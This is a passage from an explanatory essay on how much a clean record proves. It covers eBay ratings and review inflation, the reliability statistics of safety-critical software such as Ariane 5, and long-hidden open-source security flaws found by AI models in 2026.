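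These results fit both ways a reputation can work. Sellers with poor records leave, as selection requires, and some of those about to leave seem to take less care, as we would expect if the hope of future sales had kept them careful. Complaints may also come faster after the first because a seller with a damaged record has less to lose. But the same results could arise without any change in motive. For example, a seller who falls ill may ship late, collect complaints and then give up. The fall in sales after a first complaint is also weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give, since worse service could cause both the complaint and the lost sales.

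### Unhappy buyers who stay silent

On eBay, the median seller has 100% positive ratings, and a seller at the 10th percentile has about 98%. In 2015 Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis argued that this is partly because buyers are less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose that 70% of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, 10% of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one, and everyone else leaves none. The table compares two sellers with 1,000 sales each.

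| | Careful seller | Careless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied buyers | 50 | 200 |
| Positive ratings | 665 | 560 |
| Negative ratings | 5 | 20 |
| Buyers who leave no rating | 330 | 420 |
| Positive ratings as a share of all ratings | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Positive ratings as a share of all sales | 66.5% | 56% |

The careless seller disappoints four times as many buyers, but his usual score is less than three points lower. The usual score leaves out buyers who stay silent. In this example, 90% of dissatisfied buyers and 30% of satisfied ones stay silent, so silence is evidence of dissatisfaction, with a likelihood ratio of 3.

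Deterrence is also weaker when cheated buyers don't complain. If each one complains with probability q, the camera seller's expected loss from cheating is q × $190, and he is better off staying honest only if q is at least 47%. Buyers who receive nothing will probably complain more often than that, but buyers who find a small scratch on the lens may not, so sellers have less reason to be honest about scratches.

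Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's number of positive ratings by his number of sales, as in the last row of the table. Buyers could not calculate this figure because eBay did not show them the number of sales. In an experiment on the site, some buyers saw search results that favoured sellers who scored well on this measure, and these buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. Sellers also cannot easily manipulate a score they don't know about. If eBay published it, sellers might start pestering satisfied customers for ratings, and a missing rating would then be weaker evidence of a bad experience.

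Ratings can still separate good sellers from bad ones when much of the negative feedback is missing. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate that eBay ratings identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood after 25 transactions. This supports using ratings to choose sellers, but ratings offer less protection against a seller who behaves well for 25 transactions in order to cheat afterwards.

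### How five stars became normal

People who rate sellers can become less strict over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that received a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

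Better work could have produced this rise, so the study compared the ratings with two other signs of satisfaction. One was a private rating that the marketplace had begun asking employers for, which neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars out of five.

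The other sign of inflation was in the written reviews. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted ratings also rose, so some of the improvement was probably real, but more than half of the increase over six years was inflation.

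Filippas and colleagues think rating inflation reinforces itself. Employers don't like to harm a worker's prospects, so they round their ratings up. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does more harm than before, and employers become reluctant to give even that. After ten months, the marketplace began to publish each worker's average private rating, without revealing who had given which score. The researchers found that private ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little. Workers usually could not tell who had marked them down, so fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise. Employers seem to have become more generous because their ratings now affected a worker's chances of getting work.

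Suppose that good work once earned five stars 50% of the time and poor work 5% of the time, so that five stars favoured good work by a likelihood ratio of 10. If those figures rise to 95% and 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A lower rating becomes stronger evidence of poor work, with its ratio rising from 1.9 to 8, but employers give one to only 40% of poor work, down from 95%. Someone hiring on such a marketplace should therefore expect a perfect score and look for any sign of a complaint.

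### Reviews for sale

Product reviews often mislead even when nobody has paid for them, as the comparison of diet reviews with clinical trials showed. Sellers can also buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in large private Facebook groups. The products were of many kinds, and some already had many reviews and high ratings, but almost none came from well-known brands.

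Buying reviews briefly raised a product's average rating and number of reviews. The researchers used a period when Amazon suddenly changed its review policy to test whether manipulating ratings affected sales, and concluded that it had a large effect. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had already profited from the extra sales.

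In a study of fake reviews, He and colleagues found that when sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the buyers were mostly selling poor products, rather than advertising good ones, which would do little harm. If so, a sudden burst of praise for an unknown brand can even be evidence against it.

Language models have made it almost free to write a convincing review. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Weiyao Meng, John Harvey and colleagues asked people to distinguish real product reviews from ones a model had written. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better on the same test. Style therefore gives readers little help in spotting fakes. A marketplace can still require proof of purchase, which makes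 each fake more expensive, though a determined seller can refund the reviewer. Even so, the purchase and the account are harder to produce in bulk than the text.

### A badge based on what sellers do

eBay has repeatedly changed its rules to get more information from its ratings. Until 2008, a seller could answer a complaint by giving the buyer a negative rating, so some buyers kept quiet. eBay then allowed only buyers to leave negative ratings. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, cite one study which found that sellers made more effort when only buyers could leave ratings, and another which found that the surviving sellers were better. The change therefore seems to have improved both deterrence and selection.

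eBay also awards a badge to its top sellers, and in February 2016 it changed the criteria. It had counted many kinds of complaint by buyers, some of whom blamed the seller for a carrier's delay or were simply hard to please. The new criteria relied mainly on things the seller controls.

| | Old badge | New badge |
|---|---|---|
| Negative and neutral ratings | Counted as defects | Ignored |
| Low star ratings for the item's description | Counted as defects | Ignored |
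| Buyers' claims | Counted as defects | Counted only if unresolved and eBay blames the seller |
| Sales the seller cancelled | Counted as defects | Counted as defects |
| Slow shipping | Low star ratings counted as defects | Tracking data, with a limit of 5% late |
| Highest share of sales with defects | 2% | 0.5% |

The old criteria made the badge partly a matter of luck. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical sellers who always perform perfectly but sometimes get unfair complaints. If 1% of buyers complain unfairly, a seller with 20 sales has an 82% chance of staying within the 2% limit, and one with 2,000 sales is almost certain to stay within it. If 3% complain unfairly, those chances fall to 54% and below 1%. A perfect seller could therefore lose the badge just by selling products whose buyers complain unfairly more often.

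After the change, the share of sellers with a badge became more similar across types of product. Within six months, sellers improved on the measures that the new badge used. Sellers just below the new standard improved much more than those just above it. Many sellers were therefore probably trying only to meet the standard. Among products with especially critical buyers, sales also became more concentrated among large sellers.

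The badge is now a better measure of reliable service, but it depends less on whether buyers liked what they received. Buyers' ratings are still shown separately, but the detailed ones are on the seller's profile page, which fewer than 1% of buyers open. A seller who describes a worn baseball card as nearly perfect and ships it on time can keep his badge as long as he settles any claims.

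## Safety-critical software: what a failure-free record supports

A program cannot decide to cheat, as an online seller with a perfect record can, and it does not wear out. Given the same input and internal state, it does the same thing every time. A failure-free record, meaning a period of use or testing in which nobody observed a failure, should therefore be better evidence about a program than about a seller, but only while the program keeps receiving the same kinds of input. In 1996, a European rocket exploded because its guidance software received new kinds of input.

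### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The unit had worked well on Ariane 4, and engineers reused it with practically the same software.

Part of this software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

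The alignment code converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers knew of seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three small enough. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after engine ignition the number exceeded the limit.

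The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error and let a backup take over. This works well against random hardware faults, but the backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

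On Ariane 4 the number could never reach the limit, so the software would have completed every flight whether or not it had this fault. Each successful flight therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 with respect to the fault, and even a thousand more would have been no evidence that the conversion was safe on Ariane 5.

Ground tests could have found the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. In 1992 they also decided to use a simulated unit in full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual flight data and it failed in the same way. In its statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and to test the unit's electronics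 on real trajectories.

Other equipment can also hide a software fault. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or seriously injuring patients. Its maker had reused some software from earlier machines but had not kept all of their hardware interlocks, which physically block dangerous settings. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, one of those earlier machines, the Therac-20, had the same software error that contributed to deaths on the Therac-25, but its interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, not the software alone.

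### The 3/n rule

Suppose now that conditions stay the same. Let q be the probability that a program fails on one use, and suppose that uses are independent. The program then survives n uses with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the values of q that are hard to reconcile with a clean record, we can set this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If q were above 3/n, a program would have less than a 5% chance of running n times without failing, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit on q. The limit is 1% after 300 failure-free uses and 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. For 99% confidence, it is replaced by 4.6.

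This does not mean that q is below 3/n with 95% probability, since that also depends on what the user had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, therefore prefer a Bayesian calculation. They consider a program that runs continuously and fails at an unknown constant rate of λ per hour, and they begin with a vague prior that treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving t more hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the possible rates gives

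P(no failure in t more hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. For any failure-free running time t₀, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀, which is the Lindy effect with an exponent of 1.

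Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a program was made. They also consider an engineer who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, she must already be 45.8% confident before the test, and a failure-free test raises this to 50%, so almost all of her final confidence comes from what she believed at the start.

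### One failure in a billion hours

Critical systems in civil airliners should cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

With the vague prior, a system must run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of surviving another billion. The 3/n rule requires three times as much testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years of testing with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Such systems are so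 expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but the returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's data for a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the faults left after repair are those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults.

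Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers had removed six faults from a program. If the trend continued, the program would meet the airliner requirement once testers had removed 23 faults. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing can support less demanding targets. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in every 10⁷ times the reactor needed it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give targets of 10⁻³ for its software-based part and 10⁻⁴ for a separate hardwired part. These multiply to 10⁻⁷ if the two parts fail independently. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 failure-free tests would support the software target.

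Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their earlier paper set a fixed limit for all software. They note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the procedure for judging outputs can detect wrong ones, since a billion simulated hours are little use if it accepts a dangerous output as correct.

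### Software that may have no faults

Airliner software has nevertheless performed very well. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, count about 27,000 commercial jets in service. In nearly 30 years, investigators have not blamed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service on software that followed the industry's development standard but failed to meet its own requirements.

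Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest how regulators could have been right to trust such software without billions of test hours. Before an aircraft flies, engineers examine the requirements, the design and the code. These checks say little directly about how often a program with faults would fail. They are evidence that it has no faults that could cause a serious failure, in which case it will never have one. If p is the probability that the software has no such faults, and q is the probability that it fails on each use if it has some, then

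P(no failure in n uses) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. The aircraft of one type may together make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights. If p is 99%, the chance that the software never fails is at least 99% however many flights they make.

Test flights can raise p, the probability that the software is fault-free. Suppose p starts at 90%, faulty software would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each flight (q), and 1,000 test flights pass without a failure. Fault-free software was certain to pass them all, while faulty software had a 37% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.7, which raises p to 96%. But nobody knows q. If it were one in a million, faulty software would almost certainly pass too, and p would barely change.

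Rushby and colleagues therefore use the value of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction. This value is small enough for a fault to have caused no failure in the flights so far, but large enough that it could cause one in future flights. The table applies their method to an imaginary aircraft with an initial p of 90% and a fleet that grows until the third six-month period. For each period, all earlier flights are assumed to have been free of failures.

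| Period | Failure-free flights so far | Flights planned | Chance of no failure, vague prior | Chance of no failure, worst case with p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 33% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 67% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 72,000 | 9,000 | 89% | 99.5% |

The worst case depends on p and on the ratio of planned flights to completed ones. Confidence does not grow between the first two periods, because the fleet expands as quickly as the record, but it grows once the fleet stops expanding. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" and argue that it explains how aircraft certification works in practice. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a similar plan for releasing self-driving vehicles in stages.

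Dividing the flights into periods does not make the software safer. If the manufacturer had to promise 100 million flights without failure at the start, the worst-case chance of keeping that promise would be about 90%, the same as p. Dividing them helps because few aircraft fly while there is little evidence, and the regulator can ground them after a failure, although the first failure may be a crash.

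The argument depends on a good estimate of p. Suppose a development method has produced n systems, all fault-free, and we began with no opinion about how often it succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next system is also fault-free as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, and engineers rarely know that a system is fault-free, only that it hasn't failed yet. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. The answers would show what certifiers believe, but would still need checking against failures in service.

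Software can also be dangerous when it meets its requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because a rule delayed some of its braking devices until sensors registered weight on both main landing gear struts. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 also met its requirements, which made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. Leveson and Turner report that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements. Checking code against its requirements misses these errors, so p should be lower than a count of coding faults would suggest.

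### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has run for years but wasn't developed to a safety standard. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, they can argue that such software is "proven in use". An advisory annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how much failure-free use each of the standard's four safety levels calls for. The table gives the figures for 95% confidence.

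| Safety level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These come from applying the 3/n rule to the strict end of each range. A "demand" is an occasion when a safety system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown.

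Manufacturers' claims can be much looser. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes working for the American nuclear regulator on a company's proposal to use its software in new reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without failing. Fifty years of continuous running on one machine is about 438,000 hours, roughly a seventh of the hours the table lists for level 1. Hours on other machines would count too, but only if someone would have noticed and recorded any failures.

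Experts also disagree about the standard's criteria. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Ladkin, 2013), a contributor to the discussion reports that the German national committee considered them inappropriate and that many of the standard's maintainers were dissatisfied with them in some way.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical method itself, because it assumes that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. They imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. By the 3/n rule, its record before the failure would support a failure probability below 1 in 20,000. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and would have failed the next day.

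They also point out that a million copies running for an hour each cannot reveal a fault that takes two hours to appear. They list conditions that real records seldom meet, such as unchanged software, the same hardware and an identical pattern of use. DO-178C, the aviation standard they favour, does not assign failure rates to software.

Littlewood and Strigini reply to this kind of criticism in their 2011 article. They argue that calling one set of development practices safer than another is a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail, which is naturally expressed as a probability. This is a good reason to keep using probabilities, but it doesn't justify counting the wrong thing. The calendar program's 35,040 hours did not include a 29 February, so they did not test that fault at all.

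Incomplete records cause similar problems. A self-driving vehicle's safety monitor can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. Salako and Muhammad show that if the log counts failures without separating these two types, assessors who try to interpret it cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Tests that are not independent

The pessimistic choice of q in the aircraft example is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can justify, for example that she is 90% confident that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, instead of choosing a complete prior. She then finds the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that the least favourable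 prior depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

Salako and Zhao used the method to examine the assumption that tests are independent. In their model, x is the probability of failure on each test, and λ is the probability that a failure follows another failure. Tests are independent when λ equals x, but if λ is larger, both failures and successes cluster. If λ is 1, the first result decides all the others. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so a million passes are no better evidence than one.

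They found that if an assessor gives even a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests, her conservative confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the software is good and fails on 1 test in 100,000. There is a 35% chance that it is bad and fails on 1 test in 1,000, with each result independent of the others. In the remaining 5% of cases, it is equally bad, but the first test result determines all the others. The table gives the probability that the software is good. The second column treats all tests as independent, and the last column assumes that good software has no faults.

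| Clean tests | Independence certain | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, good software fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 82% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.05% | 92% |

The first 10,000 failure-free tests mostly rule out the possibility that the software is bad and the tests are independent. After that, the record starts to look too good. Software that fails once in 100,000 tests should fail about ten times in a million, so a million tests without a failure suggest that something is wrong with the tests. They may all be easy, or the procedure that judges the outputs may miss failures. If the software may have no faults, that could explain a perfect record, so confidence does not collapse. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction.

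A follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that in some cases a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. It also gives reasons to expect failures to cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a self-driving vehicle to make several mistakes in a row, and a storm can put an aircraft's control software under increasing strain. Assessors can reduce the problem by varying the tests and by planting known faults to see whether the procedure catches them, but not by running more of the same tests.

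### Moving a record to new conditions

When conditions change, engineers tend either to count the whole old record or to discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published in August 2026, use conservative Bayesian inference to count part of it. Their example is a self-driving vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They measure its experience in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and they want to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They assume that:

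- the vehicle and its software stay the same;
- it has not failed in either season, and each scenario is an independent test;
- the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000;
- the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the vehicle meets the target. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this minimum to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. This ratio isn't fixed, because each additional winter scenario helps less as the winter record grows, and confidence approaches a ceiling set by the assumptions.

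The most important assumption is the 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it by supposing that difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. That difference favours summer, but the 90% figure is still a judgement. The vehicle might handle rain well and low sun badly. The example also doesn't cover a move from summer to winter, or updated software, which they leave for future work.

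For Ariane 5, the equivalent comparison would have begun with the trajectories of the two rockets. Horizontal velocity rose five times as fast on the new rocket, so engineers comparing them would have had no reason to assume that conditions were no worse and would have needed to test the guidance unit on the new trajectory.

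## Old open-source code: flaws that survived decades of scrutiny

Ariane 5's guidance software failed because the new rocket happened to give it a number the software could not handle. Attackers look for such inputs and try things no ordinary user would, so years of trouble-free use are poor evidence that a program is secure. The evidence would be better if many capable people had searched the program for security flaws (mistakes that let an attacker crash it, steal data or take control) and fixed what they found.

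Anyone can read open-source code and look for flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and read a program, somebody will soon notice each fault and somebody will see how to fix it. Many people have since concluded that old, widely used open-source code must be safe.

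### Whether OpenBSD got safer

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that searching for security flaws achieves much. From his data, he could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. If even OpenBSD did not improve with age, less careful projects presumably would not either.

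They began with version 2.3, released in May 1998, after the developers had audited the code and repaired many flaws. They used OpenBSD's security page and four public databases to collect every flaw reported over the next seven and a half years and fourteen versions, then searched old copies of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 flaws, 62% were already in version 2.3. That is about what we would expect if old and new code were equally faulty, since 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3.

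Reports of flaws in this original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, too large a drop to be explained by chance. But the improvement was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the flaws.

| Code | Million lines | Period | Flaws reported | Flaws per million lines per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | First half of the study | 58 | 1.5 |
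| Original | 10.1 | Second half of the study | 28 | 0.7 |
| Added or changed in the next seven versions | 5.8 | First four years after each release | 36 | 1.6 |

In the second half of the study, people reported flaws in the original code at about half the rate for new code. The comparison is rough. Some of the new code was for security tools, which probably attracted extra attention, but the study also counted some renamed files as new, which makes the rate for new code look lower than it was.

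Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that reports of flaws do not record how many people searched, for how long, or how skilfully.

### Few known flaws, or few people looking

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, shows how much finding flaws depends on searching for them. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, and OpenSSL began to receive far more attention. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled and developers had found and fixed 91 flaws. It concludes that a project may have few known flaws because its developers aren't looking hard for them.

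*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software and 21 in Apache Tomcat, a web server. In both projects, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The extra people may have found more flaws, or they may have joined in because there were more flaws to fix. Either way, the number of fixes is a poor measure of how many flaws are left.

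In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox from 2011. They found that both had become more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Firefox's flaws lasted less time on average than OpenBSD's, but Firefox had nearly ten times as many per line, so a short average lifetime does not show that a program has few flaws. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's flaws are found sooner because it has more developers, several test versions before each release and a mature system for tracking faults.

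Not all software improves with age. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, found no significant rise or fall in security faults across projects overall, although some projects had strong upward or downward trends.

All these studies count only flaws that somebody has found, so their data leave out any flaw that every reader has missed, however old it is.

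### The searches of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and reported that it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave copies of the model a program and its source code, with a short request to find a security flaw. Each copy focused on a different file, read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

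The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD code from 1998 that keeps track of which data has arrived over a network. It combined two mistakes. One was a missing check, which is usually harmless by itself. The other could cause a crash only if the same number was both too low and too high, which looks impossible. But the missing check allowed numbers so extreme that the computer's arithmetic gave the wrong answer to both comparisons, so one number could count as both. Someone who reviewed either mistake alone had good reason to think it harmless, and ordinary network traffic never contains such numbers. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections.

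This flaw was in the code for at least six of the seven and a half years that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it is not among their 140 because nobody had found it yet. They used a statistical model to estimate that people had found about two-thirds of the flaws in the original code by the end of 2005. Such an estimate depends on how quickly reports slow down, so it is weak evidence about flaws that the usual methods would never find.

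Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had found flaws including a 23-year-old one in another part of OpenBSD.

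FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video, had been through a different filter called fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that fuzzing tools had run one faulty line five million times without revealing the flaw. The line goes wrong only when a video divides a single frame into tens of thousands of pieces. Real videos use a handful, and a random file is very unlikely to contain tens of thousands. Five million runs without a crash were therefore almost as likely with the flaw as without it, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1, like that of Ariane 4's successful flights.

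The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a security flaw only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code. Code can thus be older than its flaws, and after a rewrite, its earlier years of use are weaker evidence that it is sound. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000, found this flaw and several others in FFmpeg. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this one critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash.

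### A warning that nobody acted on

Reviewers had noticed part of the problem in PHP and left it alone. Nearly 70% of websites use this programming language, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. Calif's *php2shell* (2026), an account by one of the teams that found the flaws, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser showed that attackers could exploit what PHP does when it reaches its memory limit. In 2020 a user reported that certain long inputs made PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, which looked like a minor nuisance. Professional auditors found the same problem in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could use it, so it stayed unfixed.

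In the summer of 2026, Calif joined an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software and searched PHP for flaws again. Its researchers did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. But they asked questions based on Esser's old findings, and within days they found the first steps of an attack. This led them to two flaws that let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Sabin reports that both flaws had existed for decades, and that researchers at the security company Wiz called the attack an exceptionally complex chain of steps. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026.

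The auditors' failure to build an attack in 2024 was weak evidence that the problem was harmless. If the attack was that complex, they would probably have failed even if the flaw was dangerous. For the same reason, a report that an AI system searched a program and found nothing is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked it.

### Server firmware without an owner

The fourth flaw was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build firmware, the software that runs before a computer's operating system starts. It was a wrong length calculation, dating from April 2008, in code that lets a machine start up over a network. An attacker who could reach the machine during startup might run their own code on it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines already in use.

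*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a flaw in the open-source firmware code EDK II survived four revisions by maintainers, reviews by auditors and tests by fuzzing projects. The flaw appears only if an oversized error message arrives during the short time when the machine is starting, so ordinary use would almost never reveal it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) adds that this part of EDK II had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

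In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same part of EDK II. So many flaws in one place are evidence of careless programming, which makes further flaws more likely, though someone might also have taken the disclosure as a sign that the code was now clean. Google's firmware team found the 2008 mistake in May 2026 with a system built on Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September by reading the code, without crash reports or testing tools.

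### What silence is worth

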